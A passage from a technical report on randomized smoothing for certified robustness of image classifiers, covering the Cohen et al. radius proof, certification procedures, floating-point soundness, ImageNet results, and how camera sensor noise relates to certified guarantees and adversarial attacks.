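Counting label changes works for networks of any size, but it yields only a noise-law guarantee. Randomized smoothing obtains a norm-ball guarantee from similar counts, but this guarantee covers the smoothed classifier's vote rather than the base classifier's single answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that such a vote can support and applied the result to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. No other certification method at the time could handle networks large enough for the task.

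### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Write $f(x)$ for the base classifier's label on reading $x$. With independent Gaussian smoothing noise in every coordinate, the smoothed classifier $g$ is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[\,f(x+\eta)=c\,], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the base classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph "bus" and 10% "tram", so that $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.1$. A disturbance $\delta$ moves the photograph from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which shifts the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ without changing its shape. If $\delta$ is short, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the share for "bus" cannot fall far.

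To find how far it can fall, we can let an opponent design the base classifier. The opponent must label as "bus" a region of readings with probability $p_1$ under the old cloud $X = x+\eta$, and wants that region to have as little probability as possible under the new cloud $Y = x+\delta+\eta$. The best strategy is to add readings in increasing order of the density ratio $\mu_Y/\mu_X$ until the region's probability under $X$ reaches $p_1$. The resulting region $S$ contains every reading with a ratio of at most some threshold $t$.

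The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about statistical tests, states that no other region does better. Let $A$ be any region with the same probability $p_1$ under $X$. Outside $S$ the ratio exceeds $t$, and inside $S$ it is at most $t$, so

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[Y\in A]-\Pr[Y\in S] &= \Pr[Y\in A\setminus S]-\Pr[Y\in S\setminus A]\\ &\ge t\,\big(\Pr[X\in A\setminus S]-\Pr[X\in S\setminus A]\big)\\ &= t\,\big(\Pr[X\in A]-\Pr[X\in S]\big) = 0.\end{aligned}$$

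For two Gaussian clouds with the same $\sigma$, the ratio at a point $z$ is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It depends on $z$ only through $\delta\cdot(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the disturbance. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, in other words a half-space:

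$$S = \{\,z : \delta\cdot(z-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\,\}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the constant on the right gives $S$ probability $p_1$ under $X$. Moving the cloud by $\delta$ brings its centre closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, or $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations. Whatever the network looks like inside, the share for "bus" at the new reading is at least

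$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the share for "tram", or for any other rival, is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The label stays the same as long as the lower bound exceeds the upper one, which gives the certified radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

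With $\sigma = 0.5$, the bus photograph has a radius of 0.53. At that distance, the worst possible base classifier gives "bus" and "tram" 41% each. If only $p_1$ is available, we can replace $p_2$ with its upper bound, $1-p_1$. The formula then simplifies to $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, which is 0.42 for the bus.

The derivation also shows that the Euclidean norm comes from the Gaussian noise, not from a judgment that it suits cameras. Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ in every coordinate is the same in all directions, so the formula depends only on the Euclidean length of $\delta$.

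### Tight for the vote shares, loose for the network

Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any disturbance $\delta$ longer than $r$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at $x$ but whose smoothed version changes label at $x+\delta$. It labels a half-space on the near side "bus", a half-space on the far side "tram", and everything between them something else. Proofs from before 2019, based on differential privacy and on Rényi divergence, gave smaller radii for the same votes.

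The radius is also exactly right for a linear classifier that chooses between two labels. Smoothing does not change any of its answers. A reading at distance $D$ from the boundary has $p_1 = \Phi(D/\sigma)$, so the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ equals $D$ for every $\sigma$, even though the vote share $p_1$ falls as $\sigma$ grows.

A deep network has curved decision boundaries, which can make the certified radius much too small. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) analyses smoothing noise that is uniform in a Euclidean ball, because its geometry is simpler than that of Gaussian noise. The analysis places the reading at the tip of a cone-shaped boundary. For the narrowest cones, the guaranteed share after a disturbance falls towards zero as the dimension grows, although the real share stays close to 100%. The paper also reports tests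 on networks trained on CIFAR-10. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the share of the correct label rose when the noise ball was made slightly larger. The share would have fallen if the certificate were exact, so the certificate is not exact for those images.

The proposed remedy is to probe the base classifier with several noise distributions instead of one. The smoothed classifier still uses a single distribution, so it loses no accuracy. In theory, enough distributions bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. However, the general proof needs a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension, so for an image with 150,528 coordinates it shows little more than that the tight bound is not a fundamental limit.

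### How fast a vote share can change

The half-space bound has an equivalent form that is more convenient when the disturbance is itself random. Let $p(x)$ be the vote share of a fixed label at reading $x$. Then

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(p(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(p(x))\right| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Moving the reading by a distance $\|\delta\|_2$ changes the transformed vote share by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$, so the transformed vote share is a Lipschitz function of the reading with constant $1/\sigma$. Two other groups published this result in 2019, shortly after the radius was published. It also holds if the vote share is replaced by the average, over the smoothing noise, of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a network's confidence score.

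If a label has a share of 90% and $\sigma = 0.5$, a disturbance of length 0.25 moves the transformed share from 1.28 to somewhere between 0.78 and 1.78, so the share ends up between 78% and 96%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states both bounds and notes that they depend on neither the architecture nor the reading. The radius follows from the lower bound, because a label keeps more than half the votes as long as the disturbance's length divided by $\sigma$ is less than $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. The proof requires the same $\sigma$ for both readings, so it would have to change to cover smoothing noise that adapts to the brightness of the image.

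### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues turn the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of an image into a certificate in four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and pick the label that appears most often.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many get this label.
3. Turn the count into a Clopper-Pearson lower bound $p_L$ on the label's true share, with a tolerated error of $\alpha = 0.001$.
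4. If $p_L$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_L)$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 must use new draws because the label that wins the small vote in step 1 may have won by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. If step 1 picks the wrong label, the bound in step 3 almost always falls below one half and the procedure abstains. A wrong pick can therefore prevent a certificate, but it doesn't raise the rate of false certificates above $\alpha$.

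If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, $p_L$ is about 98.9% and the radius about $2.29\sigma$. With an exact share of 99% it would be $2.33\sigma$, so the sampling costs very little. It costs far more when the base classifier is nearly perfect. Even if every copy gets the same label, $p_L$ cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/n}$, which puts a ceiling on the radius:

| Draws, all with the same label | Guaranteed share | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
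|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | $4.35\sigma$ |

Using ten times as many draws takes ten times as much computation but raises the ceiling only from $3.81\sigma$ to $4.35\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ raises the ceiling in proportion, but the added noise also makes the images harder to recognise.

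In operation, the smoothed classifier also has to take a vote on every frame. A quick prediction uses fewer copies, and the program abstains when a statistical test cannot separate the two leading labels. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds on 2019 hardware, and the program abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The certificate covers an ideal vote with infinitely many copies, but the device uses a finite number. Just inside the certified radius, the winning label may have only 50.1% of the ideal vote, and a prediction from 100 copies will then usually abstain. A disturbance inside the ball can therefore make the classifier abstain, though it will rarely change the label. Cohen and colleagues note that a designer who wants to avoid this can certify a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

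### Rounding errors can break the proof

The theorem assumes real numbers, but a computer rounds each one to a fixed number of binary digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses this rounding to produce false certificates. In its simplest example, the reading is a single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input.

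When the program adds noise to a pixel of value 210/255, rounding makes the sum pass this check almost every time. For a pixel of value 0, only 46% of the results pass with the same noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 draws, the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, and a simpler, weaker confidence bound still gives 1.26. The black pixel is inside both radii, at a distance of 0.82, but it belongs to class 0.

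The proof fails because it relies on the overlap between the two Gaussian clouds. After rounding, the clouds still share most of their values in one dimension, but across thousands of dimensions the small loss in each coordinate compounds until they have almost no complete image in common. Voráček and Hein estimate that for typical CIFAR-10 images one can find a second image, at most two grey levels away in each coordinate, such that a noisy copy of the first has at most about a one in five million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. They then built a classifier that the standard procedure certifies as correct on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3, even though each of those images has a misclassified neighbour within distance 1. The classifier needs only ordinary linear layers and ReLUs.

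Their repair rounds every noisy image to whole grey levels before the network receives it. The theorem permits any base classifier, so the rounding can count as part of it. The rounded noise has finitely many possible values, whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any precision. The program also draws these values directly from random integers and never adds two imprecise numbers. With 64-bit integers, the chance of even one faulty draw among all the coordinates of 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is below 0.000004.

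| | Standard | Sound, one batch of noise for all images | Sound, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 draws | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 draws | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing one batch of noise for the whole test set preserves each certificate's confidence level, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky batch can invalidate many certificates at once. The certified accuracies of the standard and sound procedures never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points on 500 CIFAR-10 images. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius shrank to 0.6, which is correct.

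Networks that nobody has rigged seem to be safe in practice, and many researchers keep the standard procedure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), for example, expressly makes no claim of soundness in floating-point arithmetic. There is little reason to keep the standard procedure for a camera, because its readings are already whole numbers and the repair then adds almost no overhead. Without the repair, a manufacturer could pass an official test with a rigged network.

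### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2026

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the votes of a network trained only on clean photographs are useless. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothing noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 194, so a noisy copy looks nothing like the training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their ResNet-50 on images with the same level of noise that they later used for smoothing.

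The usual score is certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a disturbance of length 1 can change one value by 255 grey levels, 100 values by about 25 each, or 1,000 values by about 8 each.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
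|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | not reported | 29% |
| Test images | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Draws per image | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Certifying larger radii takes more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. In 2019, the smoothed classifier got 67% of the images right with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists $\sigma = 0.5$ as the best setting for radius 2. This must be a slip, because 100,000 draws at that setting cannot certify a radius above 1.91, so the 19% can only come from $\sigma = 1$.

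Most of the progress since then comes from better ways of coping with the noise. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures, and Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the proof needs no change. But the denoiser estimates the noise slightly wrong, and the resulting errors in the image can mislead a classifier trained only on clean images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the noise patterns whose denoising errors misled it most. Their accuracies are the highest in the table, falling from 56% at radius 1.5 to 40% at radius 2, and then only to 38% at radius 2.5. The drop is uneven because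 10,000 draws at $\sigma = 0.5$ can certify radii only up to 1.60, and larger radii need the noisier setting.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) combine denoising and classification in one network. The network learns to represent an image and a noisier version of it the same way. Certifying one image takes 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 draws, whereas an earlier diffusion method took 52 minutes with 10,000.

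The ranking of the two 2025 results is less certain than the table suggests. With only 100 test images, an observed 64% is compatible with a true certified accuracy anywhere between 54% and 73%. The papers also report different figures for their common baseline, Carlini's method. Hedayatnia and colleagues list it at 54% for radius 1, using a classifier with no extra training, while Lei and colleagues measured 41.4% with a smaller classifier they chose themselves. Certified accuracy evidently depends heavily on which pretrained networks a team uses.

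Some research now focuses on the computing time that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the 2019 procedure takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It replaces the votes with a second network that predicts the vote shares, and derives a safety margin from that network's errors on held-out images. The margin is reliable only to the extent that the held-out images resemble the ones the camera will see.

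*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) goes further and approximates the network near the image by a linear function. It derives an approximate distribution of the output, draws from that distribution and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the draws. This runs up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices, and the paper presents the result as a formal guarantee. But the confidence bound covers only the sampling error in those draws, not the difference between the approximation and the network, and a linear approximation for small disturbances is hard to trust when the noise has length 194. The paper's certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with those obtained by sampling the network itself.

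Smoothing is no longer the only way to certify an ImageNet classifier. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. If the score that separates two labels changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a score of $s$ proves a radius of $|s|/K$. The certificate needs one run of the network and has no confidence level, since it involves no sampling. Older networks of this type were too small for ImageNet photographs. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier models of the same type. However, every layer must obey the distance rule, so the method cannot certify a network already trained in the normal way.

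### Average radius rewards easy images

Many papers summarize their results in one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon it.

The problem is that $\Phi^{-1}$ grows steeply near 1. Raising the vote share of an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds $0.76\sigma$ to its radius. Raising a hard image from 50% to 60% adds only $0.25\sigma$, even though it gives the image a guarantee it didn't have before. A training method can therefore improve its average radius by increasing the radii of images that were already easy. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raise the average while making networks less robust on hard images. They reached the best average radius on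 CIFAR-10 with a training scheme that deliberately discards hard images.

They also prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A program that calls every MNIST image "1" is right about a tenth of the time, and noise never changes its answer, so $\sigma$ can be as large as anyone likes. With $\sigma = 10$ and 100,000 draws, each correct image gets a radius of 38.1 and the average is about 3.8, higher than the 2.886 that Hedayatnia and colleagues' trained MNIST classifier reaches at $\sigma = 1$. Researchers normally compare methods at the same $\sigma$, which prevents this trick but doesn't remove the average's bias towards easy images.

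The average also depends on the sampling budget. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws adds $0.61\sigma$ to the radius of an image when every draw votes for the top class, but less than $0.03\sigma$ when 60% do. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of $p_1$ over the test images instead of the average. That would also help sensor engineers, who could work out the certified accuracy at the radius their device requires.

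### A certified label can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that certificates may offer the appearance of security more than the substance. A certificate cannot be used to tell whether an attacker has already altered the reading. It also has the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in tests that only check for a change of label. A classifier that gives the same label a 75% share for every input gets a radius of $0.67\sigma$ everywhere. Test sets hide this problem because they include the correct labels, which a car on the road does not have.

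They add that a published certificate helps an attacker, who learns which region around an image is not worth searching, and they advise giving only trusted users access to certificates. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal for an operator.

That last conclusion goes too far for sensor noise, because no one is searching the ball for a weakness. A certificate centred on the noisy reading also covers the clean one if the designer can bound the length of the sensor's error. Cullen and colleagues accept the corresponding point for an attacker with a known limit. The objection about wrong labels still holds, because a smoothed classifier can mistake a cyclist for a signpost and still have a large certified radius.

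Their point about disturbances outside the norm ball also applies to cameras. They mention rotations and shifts of the image, which norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover. A slightly loose camera mount produces both. If the movement changes the pixel values in a frame by a root-mean-square of only 5 grey levels, the disturbance's Euclidean length is 7.6, twice the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify at $\sigma = 1$.

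## Camera noise and the Euclidean ball

A camera doesn't need a loose mount to leave the certified ball, because ordinary pixel noise is already too long to fit inside it. If each of the $d$ coordinates has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the squared errors add up to about $d\tau^2$, so

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \tau\sqrt{d}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour frame, $\sqrt d$ is 388. With $\tau = 0.02$ on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, or about 5 grey levels, the noise has a length of 7.8. This length barely changes from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 0.014. With smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, 100,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 1.9. The probability that a frame's noise falls within this radius is below $10^{-60{,}000}$, so the ball gives no useful limit on the failure probability.

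At a fixed $\sigma$, the certified radius does not grow with the number of pixels, but the noise does:

| Image | Coordinates | Noise length at $\tau = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.1 |
| 224 by 224 colour frame | 150,528 | 7.8 |
| 1920 by 1080 colour frame | 6,220,800 | 50 |

A person would find the largest frame easiest to read. A network can average neighbouring pixels, so it can tolerate a larger $\sigma$ on a larger frame, which narrows the gap.

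Certifying a ball of radius 7.8 at $\sigma = 0.5$ would take more than $10^{54}$ draws, all with the same label. With 100,000 draws, it would take $\sigma = 2.04$, about twice the difference between black and white. A radius of 1.9 covers independent noise of only about 1.25 grey levels per pixel.

### Only one direction matters

Noise outside the ball may still be harmless. Suppose the network's decision boundary near a photograph is flat and lies at a distance $D$. Let $u$ be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. The noise changes the label only if $u\cdot\delta$ exceeds $D$. This is a weighted sum of independent errors whose squared weights add up to 1, so its standard deviation is $\tau$, however many pixels there are. The failure probability is

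$$\Pr[u\cdot\delta > D] = \Phi(-D/\tau).$$

With $D = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the label changes about once in 3.5 million frames. The noise is 78 times as long as the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of it is parallel to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole disturbance along $u$, so a length of only 0.1 is enough. A disturbance of that length, spread evenly over the frame, changes each coordinate by less than a tenth of a grey level.

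To compare random and worst-case noise, choose an acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon$, find the noise length at which the network reaches it, and divide by $D$:

$$\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{D} = \frac{\sqrt d}{|\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)|}.$$

This ratio depends on $\varepsilon$ as well as $d$, although the literature usually describes it as a factor of $\sqrt d$. For the 224 by 224 frame, it is 374 if the label may change in 15% of frames, 167 for 1%, and 82 for one in a million.

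All this depends on the boundary being flat. Suppose a network gave the right label only inside a ball of radius 5 around the clean photograph. The nearest error would be fifty times further away than in the example, but noise of length 7.8 would still change the label in every frame.

### How flat are real boundaries?

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established the $\sqrt d$ gap for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are exactly flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, allowed some curvature. They picked $k$ random directions and looked for the shortest disturbance built from these directions that changes the label. With $k = d$ this is the worst case, and with $k = 1$ it is noise in a single random direction. For a flat boundary, the shortest disturbance is about $D\sqrt{d/k}$ long.

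The same result holds for a curved boundary if it bends gently enough. At every point of the boundary, a ball of radius at least $5d/k$ times $D$ (and more when $k$ is small) must fit against it on each side. Roughly, this is because the disturbance travels $D\sqrt{d/k}$, and over that distance a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ departs from its tangent plane by about $(d/k)D^2/(2R)$, which must be small compared with $D$. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, the radius must be more than 750,000 times $D$.

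Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. With $k$ equal to a hundredth of $d$, the theory predicts a gap of 10. The measured gap, averaged over 1,000 images per network, was 4% to 10% larger than predicted. Their figure of about 400 for ImageNet is simply $\sqrt d$. They illustrate it with a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F classifies as an artichoke once the random noise is clearly visible, but their systematic measurements only go up to a predicted gap of 10.

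Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) came closer to modelling a real sensor in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They assume that, over the region the noise reaches, the boundary stays between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer than $D$ and the other slightly further away. This allows for the kinks in the boundaries of ReLU networks. Their Gaussian noise may have any covariance. In a test with VGG-19 and 30,000 ImageNet photographs, they added noise only to the bright pixels and increased it until 15% of the noisy copies changed label. The gap was mostly between half and twice $\sqrt d$, or roughly 190 to 780. It was sometimes larger for pictures with many white pixels, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background.

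Most of the 8,000 photographs tested also kept their label when reduced to eight brightness levels (3 bits) per colour channel. If the levels are evenly spaced, the rounding error has a Euclidean length of about 14, roughly seven times the radius of 1.9.

The 2016 and 2018 networks are now obsolete, but the half-space approximation has held up fairly well in later tests. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 on ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level, and most images came close to this. Networks trained on noisy images also fit the prediction. A CIFAR-10 network trained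 on attacked images deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted.

An MNIST network trained on attacked images was an exception. It resisted small worst-case changes but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise of 0.3 per pixel, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn grey pixels black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

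The prediction can also fail for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the noise test had estimated the distance to a boundary that wasn't the nearest. Since nobody can check that every boundary around a photograph is flat, the half-space model explains why noise is usually harmless but doesn't certify anything.

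### A bound that does not grow with the number of pixels

The smoothed classifier needs no assumption about flatness. The bound that follows is this report's own calculation from two published theorems. It applies to white Gaussian sensor noise, meaning independent noise with the same $\tau$ in every coordinate.

1. Let $p(x+\delta)$ be the vote share of one label when sensor noise $\delta$ disturbs the clean photograph $x$. By the Lipschitz bound already described, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.
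2. Let $q$ be the median vote share over the sensor noise. At least half of all noise draws then fall in the set $A$ where the share is $q$ or more.
3. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, states that of all sets with a given probability, a half-space has the least probability close to it. A half-space with probability one half has its boundary through the centre of the noise. A draw therefore lies within a distance $t$ of $A$ with a probability of at least $\Phi(t/\tau)$.
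4. Within that distance, the transformed share is at least $\Phi^{-1}(q) - t/\sigma$. The label keeps at least half the votes if this is not negative, so the largest usable $t$ is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$.

The result is

$$\Pr[\text{the label's share falls below one half}] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\,\Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

On the transformed scale, the share varies around its median no more widely than a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau/\sigma$, regardless of how many coordinates the frame has.

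If the median share is 70%, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the spread is 0.04, so at least 99% of noisy frames have shares between 66% and 74%. The certified radius for a share of 70% is only 0.26, and the noise is about 30 times longer than that, so the ball fits camera noise badly. The theorem behind the ball still guarantees a failure probability of at most $\Phi(-13.1)$, which is below $10^{-38}$.

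In a real device, votes would go wrong by chance far more often than this. A label with a true share of 70% fails to get a majority in about 2 of every 100,000 votes among 100 copies.

The median share over the noisy frames can differ from the clean photograph's share. Sensor noise followed by smoothing noise is equivalent to a single Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, here 0.5004. A designer can therefore add noise at that level to copies of the clean photograph and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on the average share. The median is within 1.3 percentage points of the average.

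Using the share at $\sigma = 0.5$ instead would be risky. Over 150,528 coordinates, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.5004 lengthens the noise by almost half of the standard deviation of its length. A base classifier that gives the label only inside a ball around the clean photograph could therefore give it less often. In the worst case, a clean share of 70% guarantees an average of only about 53%, and a clean share of 90% guarantees about 80%. The difference between the clean share and the median can depend on the dimension, even though the spread does not.

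The small spread also helps on the road, where the device has only a noisy frame. In at least 99.9% of frames, the transformed share is no more than 0.12 above its median. So if a frame has a share of 70%, the median is at least 65.6% with 99.9% confidence. The bound on the failure probability for another frame of the same scene with fresh noise is then below $10^{-23}$. A real device would also have to allow for sampling error in the 70%.

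### Row noise can undo the guarantee

Independence between pixels is the assumption most likely to fail. If the noise is Gaussian but correlated, the same argument works with $\tau$ replaced by $\tau_{\max}$, the largest standard deviation of the noise along any single direction, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The following cases all have a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate and the same root-mean-square length of 7.8. The bounds are for a median share of 70% and $\sigma = 0.5$.

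| Noise | $\tau_{\max}$ | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every coordinate | 0.02 | below $10^{-38}$ |
| One random value per row | 0.52 | 31% |
| One random value for the whole frame | 7.8 | 49% |

A row of the frame has 672 numbers, counting three colours. When they all move together, their errors add up instead of cancelling, so the noise along a row pattern is $\sqrt{672} \approx 26$ times stronger than if they varied independently. Both kinds of shared error are usually weaker in real low-light cameras than in the table, but adding a row error of only half a grey level to the independent noise still raises the bound from below $10^{-38}$ to about one in a million.

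These bounds are pessimistic because they assume that the vote is as sensitive as the theorem allows to the pattern in which the noise is strongest. For a flat boundary, the formula from Franceschi and colleagues uses only the noise along the network's own sensitive direction $u$, with standard deviation $\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma u}$. If $u$ were a random direction, row noise would typically do no more harm than independent noise of the same strength. But networks learn their sensitive directions from pictures, and one that recognises pedestrian crossings by their stripes could easily respond to banding. Row averages from dark frames would show whether a camera produces banding, and a test with the recorded noise would show whether the network reacts to it.

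Fawzi and colleagues also searched for harmful patterns using only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and scaled at random. This reduced the number of available directions by a factor of 228, yet they still found an invisible pattern that made a network classify an image as "pineapple".

### Random tests do not find what an attacker finds

A classifier that survives every noise test can still be easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a flat boundary at distance $D$ and random disturbances drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\ell > D$. They prove that a draw crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

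$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{D^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

This is below $10^{-300}$ for an ImageNet photograph and a ball ten times as large as $D$. No feasible number of random tests would reveal the weakness, but an attacker who follows the network's gradient can find it quickly.

Sutton and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 and succeeded on 94.2% of ImageNet images. They then separately applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images, with lengths up to ten times that of the successful attack. The predicted label changed at least once for only 2.5% of the images.

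This 2.5% is far more than a flat boundary would allow. The gap is larger on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where about 41% of the attackable test images changed label at least once, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 expected for a flat boundary. Either the boundaries curve towards these images, or the attack missed errors that were much closer. Either way, the half-space approximation underestimates the errors that random noise causes for a good share of images.

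Random tests work when typical images lie almost on the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the margin shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, and the failure probability stays above a fixed value. Camera noise with a fixed $\tau$ per pixel has a length that grows with $\sqrt d$, so its failure probability also stays above a fixed value. For a flat boundary, that probability is $\Phi(-D/\tau)$ regardless of the number of pixels.

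The isoperimetric inequality also implies that a base classifier that rarely fails under camera noise can still be vulnerable to small attacks. Ford and colleagues use it to show that if a classifier errs with probability $\mu$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With $\tau = 0.02$ and one failure in a billion frames, that distance is 0.12.

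Training can improve one kind of robustness without the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks under random noise and under attack. The table shows four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise uniform over an $\ell_\infty$ ball of the stated radius. Zhang and colleagues measure noise robustness only on images the network gets right without noise, so the last two columns give their figure multiplied by the clean accuracy.

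| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right with and without noise, radius 0.03 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | near 0% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Attacked | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, because training on attacked images improves robustness to both noise and attacks. The products in the table suggest otherwise for a sensor that nobody attacks. Compared with training on attacked images, training with Gaussian noise does as well at the larger radius and gets 9 percentage points more images right at the smaller one. Training on attacked images is therefore worth the lost accuracy only if someone might tamper with the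 readings.

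## Microphones and engine sensors: how units and preprocessing change the guarantee

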